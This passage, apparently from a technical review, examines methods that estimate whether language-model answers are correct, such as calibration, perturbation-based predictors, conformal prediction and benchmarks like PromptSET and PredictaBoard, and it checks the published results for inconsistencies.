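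The reported five-point gain in accuracy appears to be a gain in how often the confidence method correctly classifies an answer as right or wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues define accuracy as the share of the language model's answers that are right, but this share cannot depend on the confidence method. For Llama on MMLU, the reported accuracy ranges from 44.6% to 73.4% across methods, although the model got 64.4% of the questions right in every case.

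### A limit on ECE, and two rows that break it

The Brier score sets a limit on how large the ECE can be, which makes it possible to check published results without the original data. In each bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is the size of the average difference $\hat{p}_i - y_i$. Positive and negative differences can cancel within a bin, so the weighted sum of the gaps is at most the average size of the individual differences. That average is in turn at most the square root of the average squared difference:

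$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)\right| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\hat{p}_i - y_i| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2} = \sqrt{\mathrm{BS}}$$

Therefore ECE² cannot exceed the Brier score, whatever the number of bins. The bound also holds for results averaged over subjects, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares.

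For Qwen2.5 32B on multiple-choice MMLU, LitCab has a reported ECE of 43.2% and a Brier score of 15.9%. This is impossible, because an ECE of 43.2% requires a Brier score of at least 18.7%. The smaller Qwen model has the same problem. Its ECE of 45.6% requires a Brier score of at least 20.8%, and the reported value is 20.0%. Rounding is too small to explain either case. These are the only two of the 120 combinations of method, model and test in the full results with a Brier score below the minimum.

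Therefore, either at least one number in each row is wrong or the two measures come from different sets of scores. If the Brier scores are right, the ECE was at most 39.9% for the larger model and 44.7% for the smaller one. CCPS could still have a large lead, but the published ECEs do not show how large.

Temperature scaling should not change the AUROC of P(True), because dividing the logits for "yes" and "no" by one fixed number keeps all the answers in the same order. AUROC stays at 0.503 for Qwen2.5 32B on MMLU-Pro, but it rises from 0.526 to 0.565 for the 14B model on open-ended questions. Something besides the temperature must therefore differ between the 14B model's scaled and unscaled results.

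### CaliDist and the two overconfident models

Jawad and Caragea included temperature scaling for the four open models they tested. The table gives ECE and then the Brier score, averaged over seven datasets of 1,000 test questions each. The CaliDist results are for the distractor style with the lowest average ECE. All ECE and Brier figures from here on are multiplied by 100.

| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | CaliDist |
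|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.18, 20.91 | 7.42, 18.15 | 4.08, 17.98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16.20, 21.13 | 8.07, 18.75 | 4.34, 18.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.26, 26.51 | 24.13, 24.98 | 3.77, 17.59 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.11, 35.07 | 32.42, 33.26 | 4.40, 20.18 |

On Llama, CaliDist has an ECE of 4.08, compared with 7.42 for temperature scaling, but its Brier score is only 0.17 lower. If the calibration gap were the same for all answers, the reduction in ECE would by itself lower the Brier score by 0.38. The smaller drop suggests that CaliDist separates right answers from wrong ones no better than temperature scaling on this model, and perhaps slightly worse. Temperature scaling had the better Brier score on three of the seven datasets.

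Overconfidence in the uncorrected models is a simpler explanation than stability for the large gains on Qwen3 and Gemma. When a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, its ECE and Brier score are both close to its error rate, and the uncorrected figures for these two models fit that pattern. The prompts asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which may partly explain the overconfidence, given Nakkiran and colleagues' finding about reasoning and calibration.

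Giving every answer in a dataset that dataset's accuracy as its confidence score would produce an average Brier score of about 18.5 for Qwen3 and 21.5 for Gemma, as estimated from the error rates. This alone would achieve roughly nine tenths of CaliDist's improvement over the uncorrected confidence. Platt scaling with the same 200 labelled answers could have achieved nearly all of that gain without any distractors.

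The remaining tenth may still be valuable, and the AUROC results show that stability contributes something. Jawad and Caragea report them for Qwen3 on four datasets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected confidence | Self-consistency | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI (relations between scientific sentences) | 0.638 | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.776 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.606 | 0.534 | 0.707 |
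| PPDB (detecting paraphrases) | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.640 |

If CaliDist only applied an increasing function to the original confidence, the AUROC would stay the same, so the average gain of eight points comes from the distractors. This is the best evidence in the paper that stability adds information beyond confidence, but it covers only one model, whose own confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct.

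### Why did temperature scaling fail on Qwen3?

Overconfidence alone should not make temperature scaling fail, because the temperature T can be as high as necessary. As T rises, the label probabilities become more equal, and average confidence falls smoothly from nearly 1 towards one divided by the number of labels. At some temperature, average confidence equals the model's accuracy.

The problem is easy to see on PPDB, which has two labels. Qwen3 got about 60% of these questions right. An extremely high temperature would give every answer a confidence of 0.5, for an ECE of about 10 and a Brier score of exactly 25. The reported ECE and Brier score with temperature scaling are 38.80 and 39.05, hardly better than the uncorrected 39.46 and 39.66.

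Temperature scaling is supposed to minimize the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right label. Giving both labels equal probability would make this average 0.69. With confidence still near 0.98 and about 40% of answers wrong, the average must be above 1.5. The fitted temperature therefore seems far from the best one.

Jawad and Caragea give no specific reason for this. They attribute CaliDist's general lead over temperature scaling to its ability to lower the confidence of unstable answers only, whereas temperature scaling treats all answers alike. That could explain a difference in ranking, but a single temperature is enough to correct average overconfidence. The temperature search may have covered too narrow a range or stopped too early. Or the softmax may have covered the whole vocabulary instead of only the answer labels, so that a high temperature would have moved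 probability to thousands of irrelevant tokens. Whatever the cause, the results for Qwen3 and Gemma do not show that CaliDist beats a well-fitted temperature.

### Other calibration methods with the same 200 labels

Jawad and Caragea compared CaliDist with vector scaling and isotonic regression on two datasets, using Llama and the same 200 labelled answers for each method.

| Method | MNLI, ECE and Brier score | PPDB, ECE and Brier score |
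|---|---|---|
| Vector scaling | 3.47, 18.29 | 3.69, 18.18 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.31, 19.21 | 4.33, 18.91 |
| CaliDist | 2.80, 19.01 | 2.46, 18.02 |

Vector scaling has the better Brier score on MNLI, although the published table shows CaliDist's score in bold. Llama's uncorrected confidence on MNLI already had an ECE of 2.81 and a Brier score of 19.01, so CaliDist changed almost nothing.

Differences of less than a point in ECE also mean little with 1,000 test answers. If a perfectly calibrated predictor spread the answers evenly over five bins and about 75% were right, chance differences between confidence and accuracy would still produce an ECE of about 2.4 points.

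On PPDB, the CaliDist figures in this comparison do not match the main results for the same model, which give an ECE of 7.02 and a Brier score of 19.16 for this distractor style. The main results for the other two styles do not match either. With the main-results figures, vector scaling would beat CaliDist on both measures. The two tables may come from different runs or settings.

### Comparison with sampling and stated confidence

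The sampling methods used 15 calls and no labels. On MSciNLI with Llama, the entropy version of self-consistency had an ECE of 28.05, compared with 8.02 for CaliDist using one assertion for each rejected label. Jawad and Caragea count three calls for CaliDist and report that it used about a fifth as many tokens. But MSciNLI has four labels, so CaliDist needs three distracted prompts plus the original. Counting all four calls, it still used only about a third as many tokens with assertions, and slightly fewer with corrupted samples. However, its lower ECE again partly reflects its 200 labels.

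Sampling has the advantage on mathematical problems, even without labels. On GSM8K with Llama, CaliDist had a slightly lower ECE than self-consistency (5.51 against 6.12) but a far worse Brier score (14.13 against 7.83). On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, self-consistency also had the better Brier score for Llama, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini. This is partly because self-consistency takes a majority vote, which can replace a wrong first answer with a right one, while CaliDist always keeps the first answer. With 15 calls, self-consistency may therefore give better answers as well as a confidence score.

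A black-box method would be most useful for models that give no token probabilities. For these, Jawad and Caragea tested CaliDist on stated confidence. It cut the average ECE from 18.00 to 9.50 for Llama and from 14.80 to 6.26 for Qwen3. Their table shows small increases in ECE for Qwen3 on HellaSwag with all three distractor styles and for Llama on AQuA with two of them, although they write that CaliDist lowered ECE in every setting.

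For the two commercial models, the gains almost disappear:

| Average ECE | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 11.85 | 12.69 |
| CaliDist with assertions | 12.19 | 13.00 |
| CaliDist with probing questions | 12.14 | 12.73 |
| CaliDist with corrupted samples | 10.94 | 12.30 |

The Brier scores also barely changed, by 0.3 at most. But with token probabilities, CaliDist reduced the ECE of GPT-4o mini from 20.60 to as little as 2.82 and its Brier score from 20.83 to 14.05. A constant score for each dataset would have reduced the Brier score to about 15.5, so most of the gain again comes from the labels.

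Platt scaling and isotonic regression can be applied to stated confidence, but Jawad and Caragea describe both as needing logits and did not test them this way. Platt scaling of stated confidence would need the same 200 labels as CaliDist and only one call per question, so it is the natural comparison for black-box models.

### The comparison with SPUQ

SPUQ is the only other perturbation method in the CaliDist experiments, and two entries in that comparison look like copying errors. On AQuA, SPUQ has an ECE of 11.88 and a Brier score of 29.64 for both Llama and Qwen3. Two models with different accuracy are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures. CaliDist's ECE of 3.77 and Brier score of 17.59 for Qwen3 on AQuA are identical to its averages over all seven datasets in the main results. Its AQuA scores in the main results are 3.27 and 11.17, so the second apparent error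 makes CaliDist look worse than it was.

The CommonsenseQA results do not have this problem. CaliDist's ECE was 4.73 for Llama and 1.57 for Qwen3, compared with 12.68 and 11.52 for SPUQ. But SPUQ's Brier scores, 21.45 and 17.69, were worse than the 16.57 and 16.91 for the models' uncorrected confidence. By Brier score, SPUQ was therefore an easier baseline to beat than uncorrected confidence, which requires no extra computation.

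## Whether predictors work on new data, new models and new perturbations

Most of the scores reported so far come from predictors trained on labelled answers from the same dataset, language model and kind of perturbation as the test. In practice, something usually changes. The questions may be new but of a familiar kind, they may come from another dataset or subject, or the language model or perturbations may be different. A user with plenty of labels for the new situation could train a new predictor, so an existing one is most valuable where labels are scarce.

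### How ranking can survive while calibration fails

Suppose a predictor's only input is whether an answer is stable, and that 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers are stable. In the training dataset, 80 of 100 answers are right. In a harder dataset, only 40 of 100 are right, but the same percentages of right and wrong answers are stable.

| | Training dataset | Harder dataset |
|---|---|---|
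| Right answers (stable, unstable) | 72, 8 | 36, 4 |
| Wrong answers (stable, unstable) | 8, 12 | 24, 36 |
| Accuracy of stable answers | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy of unstable answers | 40% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE with scores of 0.90 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.270 |

The predictor learned to output 0.90 for stable answers and 0.40 for unstable ones. On the harder dataset it ranks answers as well as before, but both scores are 0.30 too high. As a result, its Brier score is worse than the 0.240 that a constant score of 0.40 would get.

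This failure is easy to repair. If only the accuracy has changed, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the odds that an answer is right change by a known factor:

$$\frac{\hat p'}{1-\hat p'} = \frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here the factor is 1/6, which turns 0.90 into 0.60 and 0.40 into 0.10. In a logistic regression, this means subtracting 1.79 from the constant $b$. The user needs to estimate the model's accuracy on the new data, but doesn't need new weights.

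Adjusting a predictor's constant does not help if a feature's relation to the outcome has changed. On SimpleQA, most models changed their right answers more often than their wrong ones under paraphrase. If 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones are stable, a predictor that scores stable answers as more likely to be right has an AUROC of 0.40, and adjusting the constant does not change how it ranks the answers.

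Other features don't apply to the new data. Pedapati and colleagues' classifiers for SQuAD rely almost entirely on reordering and repeating the sentences of a passage, so they would be poorly suited to questions without one. Pedapati and colleagues test transfer only between models. They say transfer between datasets is harder, partly because some datasets have no passages.

### New questions about new people

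Even a test on unseen questions can be too easy if they resemble the training questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a predictor based on removing keywords.

Tong and colleagues' method is for questions where a model chooses between two candidates. In one example, the question is which musician is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The right answer is Rod Stewart, but the model picks Eric Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this outweighs the clue that rules Clapton out. If so, the model should answer correctly once the label's name is removed. When the original answer is right, removing the decisive clue should leave the model undecided.

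The size of the effect alone does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On ScientistQA, a set of similar questions about scientists, neutralizing a keyword shifted the preference between the candidates by an average of 0.453 for wrong answers and 0.500 for right ones. The direction of the effect matters more: for 91 wrong answers, neutralizing a phrase that supported the wrong candidate raised the share of right answers in new samples from 37.9% to 52.4%, while neutralizing a phrase that supported the right candidate lowered it to 15.4%.

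The predictor collects its features in three steps:

1. Divide the prompt into two-word spans. Neutralize each span $s$ in turn by replacing its embeddings with the model's average embedding, and record the effect $u_s = m(x) - m(x \setminus s)$. Here $m$ is the log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the alternative.
2. Delete the span with the largest effect from the text and repeat the first step on what remains.
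3. Combine the five largest effects from each round with summaries of the hidden states and of how the hidden states changed. This gives 127 features.

A logistic regression predicts whether the original answer is correct. In a timing test with Llama 3.1 8B, the method needed about 74 perturbed prompts per question.

ScientistQA contains several questions about the same scientist, so a random split puts questions about one scientist in both the training and test sets. The table compares the random split with a split by scientist, using questions where a separate test indicated that the model knew the relevant facts. The hidden-state probe is a small neural network that uses no perturbation.

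| Model | Keyword predictor, new people | Keyword predictor, random split | Hidden-state probe, new people | Hidden-state probe, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.824 | 0.846 | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.713 | 0.863 |

With a random split, the two methods look about equally good. When they are tested on scientists who were not in the training data, the probe's AUROC is 14 to 19 points lower, while the keyword predictor's is at most three points lower. The two designs also use different numbers of test splits, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The probe had apparently learned a good deal about particular scientists, which helped it on the random split. The probes that Sternfeld and colleagues trained on mutated coding prompts may have had the same advantage.

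### Hidden states with and without perturbation

The keyword predictor and the probe differ in more than their use of perturbation, so Tong and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They trained one classifier on unperturbed hidden states for both candidates and the generated answer, and another on the same features plus the changes in hidden state caused by neutralizing keywords. Both classifiers used the same questions and the same splits by person.

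They then froze the classifiers trained on ScientistQA and applied them to new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | ScientistQA, hidden states | With perturbation | Gain | New domains, hidden states | With perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.016 | 0.854 | 0.896 | 0.042 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.018 | 0.695 | 0.832 | 0.137 |
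| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.091 | 0.627 | 0.829 | 0.202 |

On ScientistQA, perturbation adds less than two points for Llama and Mistral, despite requiring dozens of extra prompts per question. On the new domains, it adds 4 to 20 points. Classifiers without perturbation lost 4 to 14 points when applied to these domains, while those with it lost at most 2.4, and Mistral's improved slightly. Tong and colleagues conclude that perturbation helps most clearly under distribution shift. One plausible reason is that a hidden state contains much information about the person in question, whereas the change caused by removing a misleading clue may be similar for a scientist and a building.

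This is the most direct evidence that perturbation helps a predictor transfer, but the shift is narrow. Tong and colleagues built the new questions in the same format as ScientistQA, with two candidates and distinguishing facts, and kept only those where the model knew about both candidates. The test sets contain 350 to 477 questions, depending on the model, and the comparison has no confidence intervals.

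The two-candidate format also gives both classifiers help that an open question would not. Whenever the model is wrong, the other candidate is the right answer, and its hidden state is among the features. When Tong and colleagues removed the other candidate from the full predictor, AUROC on ScientistQA fell from 0.902 to 0.866 for Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 for Qwen.

The perturbed version uses far more computation than the unperturbed one. Using that extra computation for repeated sampling instead would probably not have worked as well on ScientistQA, where three sampling-based scores reached only 0.518 to 0.593 for Llama.

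The full predictor ranked answers well on the new domains, but its decision threshold did not transfer to them. Tong and colleagues also measured its balanced accuracy with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the predictor accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects.

| Model | AUROC, ScientistQA | AUROC, new domains | Balanced accuracy, ScientistQA | Balanced accuracy, new domains |
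|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.791 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.739 | 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.778 | 0.671 |

For Llama and Mistral, the ranking improved but the decisions got worse. A change in the error rate cannot explain this, because balanced accuracy gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each. In the invented example above, it is 0.75 on both datasets. The scores must have shifted relative to the threshold, so a user would need some labelled answers from the new domain to choose a new threshold.

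### New datasets and tasks

A predictor's performance drops more when it moves to a different task. Tong and colleagues trained the full predictor on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic.

| Model | AUROC on DROP, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC on DROP, trained on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.709 | 0.919 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.852 | 0.968 |
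| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.705 | 0.907 |

The transferred predictors are well above chance, but they score 12 to 21 points lower than predictors trained on DROP. Both the subject matter and the meaning of the features change between the two datasets. In the TriviaQA test, the model chooses between the right answer and a distractor, so the alternative to a wrong answer is always right. DROP supplies no alternatives, so a language model generates one for each answer, and it may also be wrong. When both are wrong, removing a misleading phrase cannot reveal support for the right answer, because it is not one of the two being compared.

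The main results for CCPS, which perturbs the final hidden state, include a broader transfer test. Khanmohammadi and colleagues train it on questions from 16 datasets and test it on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are not among them. Many of the 16 test everyday reasoning (such as HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande), reading (BoolQ and MultiRC) or whether one sentence implies another. Others are closer to the test sets, with science questions in ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQ and mathematics problems in MathQA. MMLU adds many academic and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions, often with more than four options.

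The subject and difficulty therefore change, but the format hardly does. Every multiple-choice prompt contains five worked examples, and the model replies with one letter. The open-ended version of MMLU has its own predictor, trained on open-ended answers, so it doesn't test whether a predictor transfers between formats.

Calibration held up better than ranking, the opposite of what happened in the invented example. From MMLU to MMLU-Pro, the AUROC of CCPS fell by 5 to 9 points for the four models, but its ECE improved from around 6 to between 4.2 and 4.6. The ECE of calibration tuning roughly doubled for Llama and Mistral. CCPS probably stayed calibrated because its features include entropy and the gaps between logits, which tend to reflect how hard a question is for the model, so its scores could fall along with the model's accuracy.

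ECE could have dropped on the harder test without any improvement in calibration, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues average it over subjects, and chance raises it more in subjects with fewer questions. MMLU divides about 14,000 questions among 57 subjects, while MMLU-Pro divides about 12,000 among 14. If a perfectly calibrated predictor spread its answers over five bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 5 points for an average MMLU subject and about 3 for an average MMLU-Pro subject. By this estimate, most of the ECE of CCPS on both tests could be noise, which is a good result for a predictor on new data. The lower AUROC is harder to interpret because MMLU-Pro may be a harder test for any predictor. Measuring how much of the loss comes from the shift would require a predictor trained on MMLU-Pro itself.

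The main results for CaliDist do not test this kind of transfer, because Jawad and Caragea fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each task. Reusing those values elsewhere would be risky when the number of labels changes. With one distractor per rejected label and the same $\delta$, an answer that flips with full confidence, but only in response to the distractor for its closest rival, gets a raw reliability score almost twice as high with ten labels as with three.

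### Another language model

A predictor that reads hidden states is usually specific to one language model, because the numbers in a hidden state have no shared meaning across models and the number of dimensions may differ. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe CCPS as general because it works on four models from three families, but they train a separate predictor for each model. CCPS's 75 features could be computed for any open model, but a push of length 20 may be large for one model and small for another.

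Features computed from the text of answers are easier to transfer to other models, since the number of distinct meanings among five answers is on the same scale for every model. Pedapati and colleagues tested each model's classifier on the other models' answers to the same dataset, which gave 48 transfers across four models and four question-answering datasets. AUROC was about two points lower on average than with the target model's own classifier, and at most four points lower in 45 of the 48 transfers. The largest drop was for Flan-UL2 on CoQA, where Llama 2's classifier scored 0.79 and Flan-UL2's own scored 0.87.

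Pedapati and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on one model's answers could work for every model on the same dataset. Their results support this for ranking answers, but they don't report expected calibration error (ECE) for the transferred classifiers, and calibration is what transfer is most likely to harm. On Natural Questions, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Llama 2, so GPT-4 must have been right far more often. A classifier trained on Llama 2 would probably underestimate GPT-4's accuracy, unless GPT-4's answers were also just enough more uniform to offset the difference.

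The SQuAD transfer results are less trustworthy than the others. For Llama 2's answers, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.68 with Llama 2's own classifier, but 0.89 with Flan-UL2's and 0.90 with Mistral's, even though Llama 2's classifier has the highest AUROC of the three. Rankings of similar quality could not produce such different areas from the same answers, which adds to the earlier doubts about the SQuAD results.

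Sam and colleagues' classifier lost more than this when it moved from a small Llama model to a large one. Its features are the probabilities that a model answers "yes", which depend on how readily that particular model agrees. Consistency between answers seems to depend less on the particular model.

### Another kind of perturbation

A predictor may also be used on perturbations unlike those it was trained on, for instance when a user switches to a method that needs less compute. Tong and colleagues tested a mild version of this by neutralizing randomly chosen spans instead of the most influential ones. The table gives the full predictor's AUROC on the new domains, with the kind of span used in training listed first.

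| Model | Influential, then influential | Influential, then random | Random, then random | Random, then influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.883 | 0.920 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.843 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.853 | 0.724 | 0.757 | 0.778 |

Predictors trained on influential spans score 4 to 13 points lower when tested on random spans. Most of this drop comes from random spans being less informative, rather than from the difference between training and test spans. Training on random spans instead does not improve results on them for Mistral, and makes them worse for Llama. It helps only for Qwen, by about three points. Predictors trained on random spans also improved when tested on influential ones. The choice of perturbation therefore seems to matter at least as much at test time as in training.

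Both kinds of perturbation neutralize two words of the same prompt, and the full predictor also has features that involve no perturbation. The test is therefore little evidence that the predictor would work across larger changes, such as training on paraphrases and then testing on misleading hints. There is reason to expect it to predict poorly in such cases, because Zhang and colleagues found that the effects of different kinds of irrelevant text were only loosely correlated, and those kinds of text are more alike than a paraphrase and a misleading hint such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is".

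### Whether the confidence score itself is stable

A confidence score can change when someone rewords the question, even if the answer stays the same. A score based on a few paraphrases also varies by chance, depending on which paraphrases are sampled. Suppose each paraphrase of a question has a 70% chance of reproducing the original answer, and the predictor is the earlier logistic regression on stability, with $b = -1$ and $w = 3$. With five paraphrases, at least four reproduce the answer 53% of the time, which gives a score of 0.80 or more. Two or fewer reproduce it 16% of the time, which gives 0.55 or less. Two users who ask the same question could therefore receive different scores for the same answer.

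Xin and colleagues designed their sets of multiple-choice options to be less sensitive to rewording. The sets also come with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on how the threshold is chosen. For each of seven datasets they use 40% of 10,000 questions to train the small network, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing. After training, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate $m$ paraphrases $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ of a question $x$. For each option $y$, average the network's probabilities $P$ and subtract the result from 1:

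$$S(x, y) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y \mid x'_j)$$

2. Compute this score for the correct option of each of the $n$ calibration questions, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the list, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. With 3,000 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 2,701st score.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

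If the threshold is 0.70, an option needs an average probability of at least 0.30 to be included in the set. A question whose four options average 0.55, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.05 then gets a set of two options.

The set contains the correct option with probability at least $1-\alpha$ however bad the network is, although a worse network produces larger sets. This guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the new question's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the calibration scores. The chance that it falls within the first 2,701 of 3,001 positions is then just over 90%. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct option) can be lower on a difficult subject. It also doesn't extend to questions from a different dataset.

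Rewording only the test questions breaks the ordinary argument, because the calibration questions have their original wording. Xin and colleagues restore it with an assumption they call distributional closedness. Let $T(\cdot \mid x)$ be the distribution of paraphrases that a program generates from $x$. The assumption is that

$$T(\cdot \mid x') = T(\cdot \mid x)$$

for practically every paraphrase $x'$ of $x$. In other words, paraphrasing a paraphrase must give the same range of wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. The scores for a reworded test question then have the same distribution as if nobody had reworded it.

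This assumption is much stronger than requiring paraphrases to keep the meaning. If the program can turn $x$ into $x'$, it must also return $x'$ unchanged, with the same probability, when given $x'$ as input. A program that always changes its input therefore cannot satisfy the assumption. Real paraphrasing programs may also drift a little further from the original each time, or settle into a uniform style. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may hold only approximately, and they bound how much coverage can change when it fails.

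The table gives coverage and average set size for Qwen3-8B when only the test questions are reworded. The target coverage is 90%, and each question has six options.

| Dataset | Network, averaged over paraphrases | Model's own probabilities, one wording | Model's own probabilities, averaged over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 92.1%, 2.26 | 90.1%, 2.55 | 84.8%, 2.21 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 92.2%, 1.31 | 88.6%, 1.62 | 87.9%, 1.53 |
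| HellaSwag | 93.2%, 1.56 | 89.2%, 1.69 | 87.3%, 1.60 |
| HaluDial (choosing a reply) | 95.9%, 1.70 | 91.4%, 3.36 | 86.2%, 2.72 |
| HaluSum (choosing a summary) | 94.2%, 1.00 | 88.7%, 2.66 | 88.2%, 2.49 |

The network's sets met the target on all five datasets and were usually the smallest. In a separate experiment with three repetitions, their average coverage was 89.8%. On MMLU, it was 90.0% with Llama 3.1 8B and 91.5% with Phi-3-small. Xin and colleagues trained a new network for each language model, so these results don't show that a network trained for one model works on another.

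The last column suggests that the assumption behind the guarantee did not hold. If it had, any score computed only from the generated paraphrases would have given about 90% coverage, including the average of the model's own probabilities. That average gave 89.7% to 91.3% coverage when the calibration and test questions were both original or both reworded, but 84.8% to 88.2% when only the test questions were reworded. With 3,000 test questions, these drops are too large to be chance. The network's good coverage therefore probably comes from its low sensitivity to wording rather than from the theorem. A user with a different paraphrasing program should check coverage on some reworded, labelled questions before relying on the 90%.

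Coverage also differs from stability, because a set can gain or lose wrong options and still contain the right one. With the model's own probabilities for a single wording, rewording a question added or removed an average of 0.356 options. The network, averaged over six wordings, reduced this to 0.171, so at most 17% of questions received a different set after rewording. The network's probability for the correct option also changed by an average of 0.060 from one wording to another, and adding paraphrases to its training data reduced this only to 0.057.

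## What independent benchmarks test and what they leave out

Researchers who propose a predictor usually choose its perturbations, datasets, baselines and language models, so scores from different papers cannot be ranked against each other. For example, Pedapati and colleagues' classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.938 for GPT-4, and CCPS reached 0.828 for Qwen2.5 32B. This difference does not show that one method is better, because the first score comes from short free-text answers graded by word overlap and the second from multiple-choice letters. The two methods also had different numbers of labelled answers.

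A shared benchmark would fix these choices before anyone ran a method. Several groups have built parts of such a benchmark, including labelled datasets, standard perturbations and common test code.

### PromptSET: labels for every wording

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) introduced the task of prompt sensitivity prediction and a dataset for it, PromptSET, in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from several articles. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo wrote nine variations of each question and answered the original and the variations. The researchers split the data by question, with 8,028 questions for training and 3,441 for testing, so a predictor is never tested on a rewording of a training question.

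In one example, Llama correctly named Wayne Knight as the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, but answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" when the question was reworded.

Despite the task's name, each label records whether the answer to one wording is correct. The labels therefore show when a model switches between a right and a wrong answer, but not when it switches between two wrong ones. Chatterjee and colleagues raised this objection to accuracy-based measures in general. Wrong answers are the norm on HotpotQA, where the published precision and recall figures imply that the models answered only about 11% of prompts correctly. The dataset also contains the models' answers, so a researcher could compare them and add stability labels.

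Razavi and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor, all of which use only the question as input. In self-evaluation, a language model predicts whether it can answer. Text classifiers are trained on the labelled questions. Query-performance methods come from research on search engines, where they estimate whether a query will retrieve good results. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a range where the two answering models differ. The first row is calculated from the published figures.

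| Predictor | TriviaQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "wrong" | 52–55 | 89 |
| Self-evaluation by Llama | 47–49 | 17 |
| Self-evaluation by Mistral | 50–52 | 37 |
| Query performance, from how specific the words are | 48–51 | 53–57 |
| Query performance, trained (BERT-PE) | 65–66 | 71 |
| Text classifier (BERT) | 66 | 53 |

Only the two trained predictors beat the constant guess on TriviaQA, and no predictor beat it on HotpotQA, although the BERT figures for HotpotQA are inconsistent with one another. Llama greatly overpredicted success on HotpotQA, predicting it for about 93% of prompts.

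Models were more likely to answer correctly when a variation more closely resembled the original. Razavi and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen similar text in training. Another possible reason is that the less similar variations had changed the question. One asks for the "geographical location" where the Blue and White Niles meet, instead of the city. The model's reply, "Sudan's confluence", counts as wrong because the reference answer is Khartoum.

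### PredictaBoard: how many questions a user can keep

Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, score a language model together with a predictor of its errors, which they call an assessor. Their main measure is the share of questions a user can keep while holding the error rate to a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. With $A(r)$ as the accuracy after rejecting the $r$ lowest-scored of $N$ questions, the measure is

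$$\mathrm{PVR}(\epsilon) = \max_r\left\{\frac{N-r}{N} : A(r) \ge 1-\epsilon\right\}$$

PVR stands for "predictably valid region". In the invented example from the first section, six of the ten answers are right. With a tolerance of 20%, the user needs an accuracy of at least 80%. Rejecting the four lowest-scored answers leaves six, of which five are right, so the PVR is 0.6. With a tolerance of 10%, the user has to reject eight answers because the answer with the third-highest score is wrong, and the PVR falls to 0.2.

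Suppose a second model gets only five of ten questions right, but its predictor ranks all five above the errors. Its PVR is also 0.6 at a tolerance of 20%, since one wrong answer in six is within that limit. At 10% its PVR is 0.5, so the less accurate model is more useful when errors are harmful.

PVR has two weaknesses. It sets the cutoff using the test answers, whereas a real user would have to set it in advance. And a model that is 80% accurate gets a PVR of 1 at a tolerance of 20%, even if its predictor is useless.

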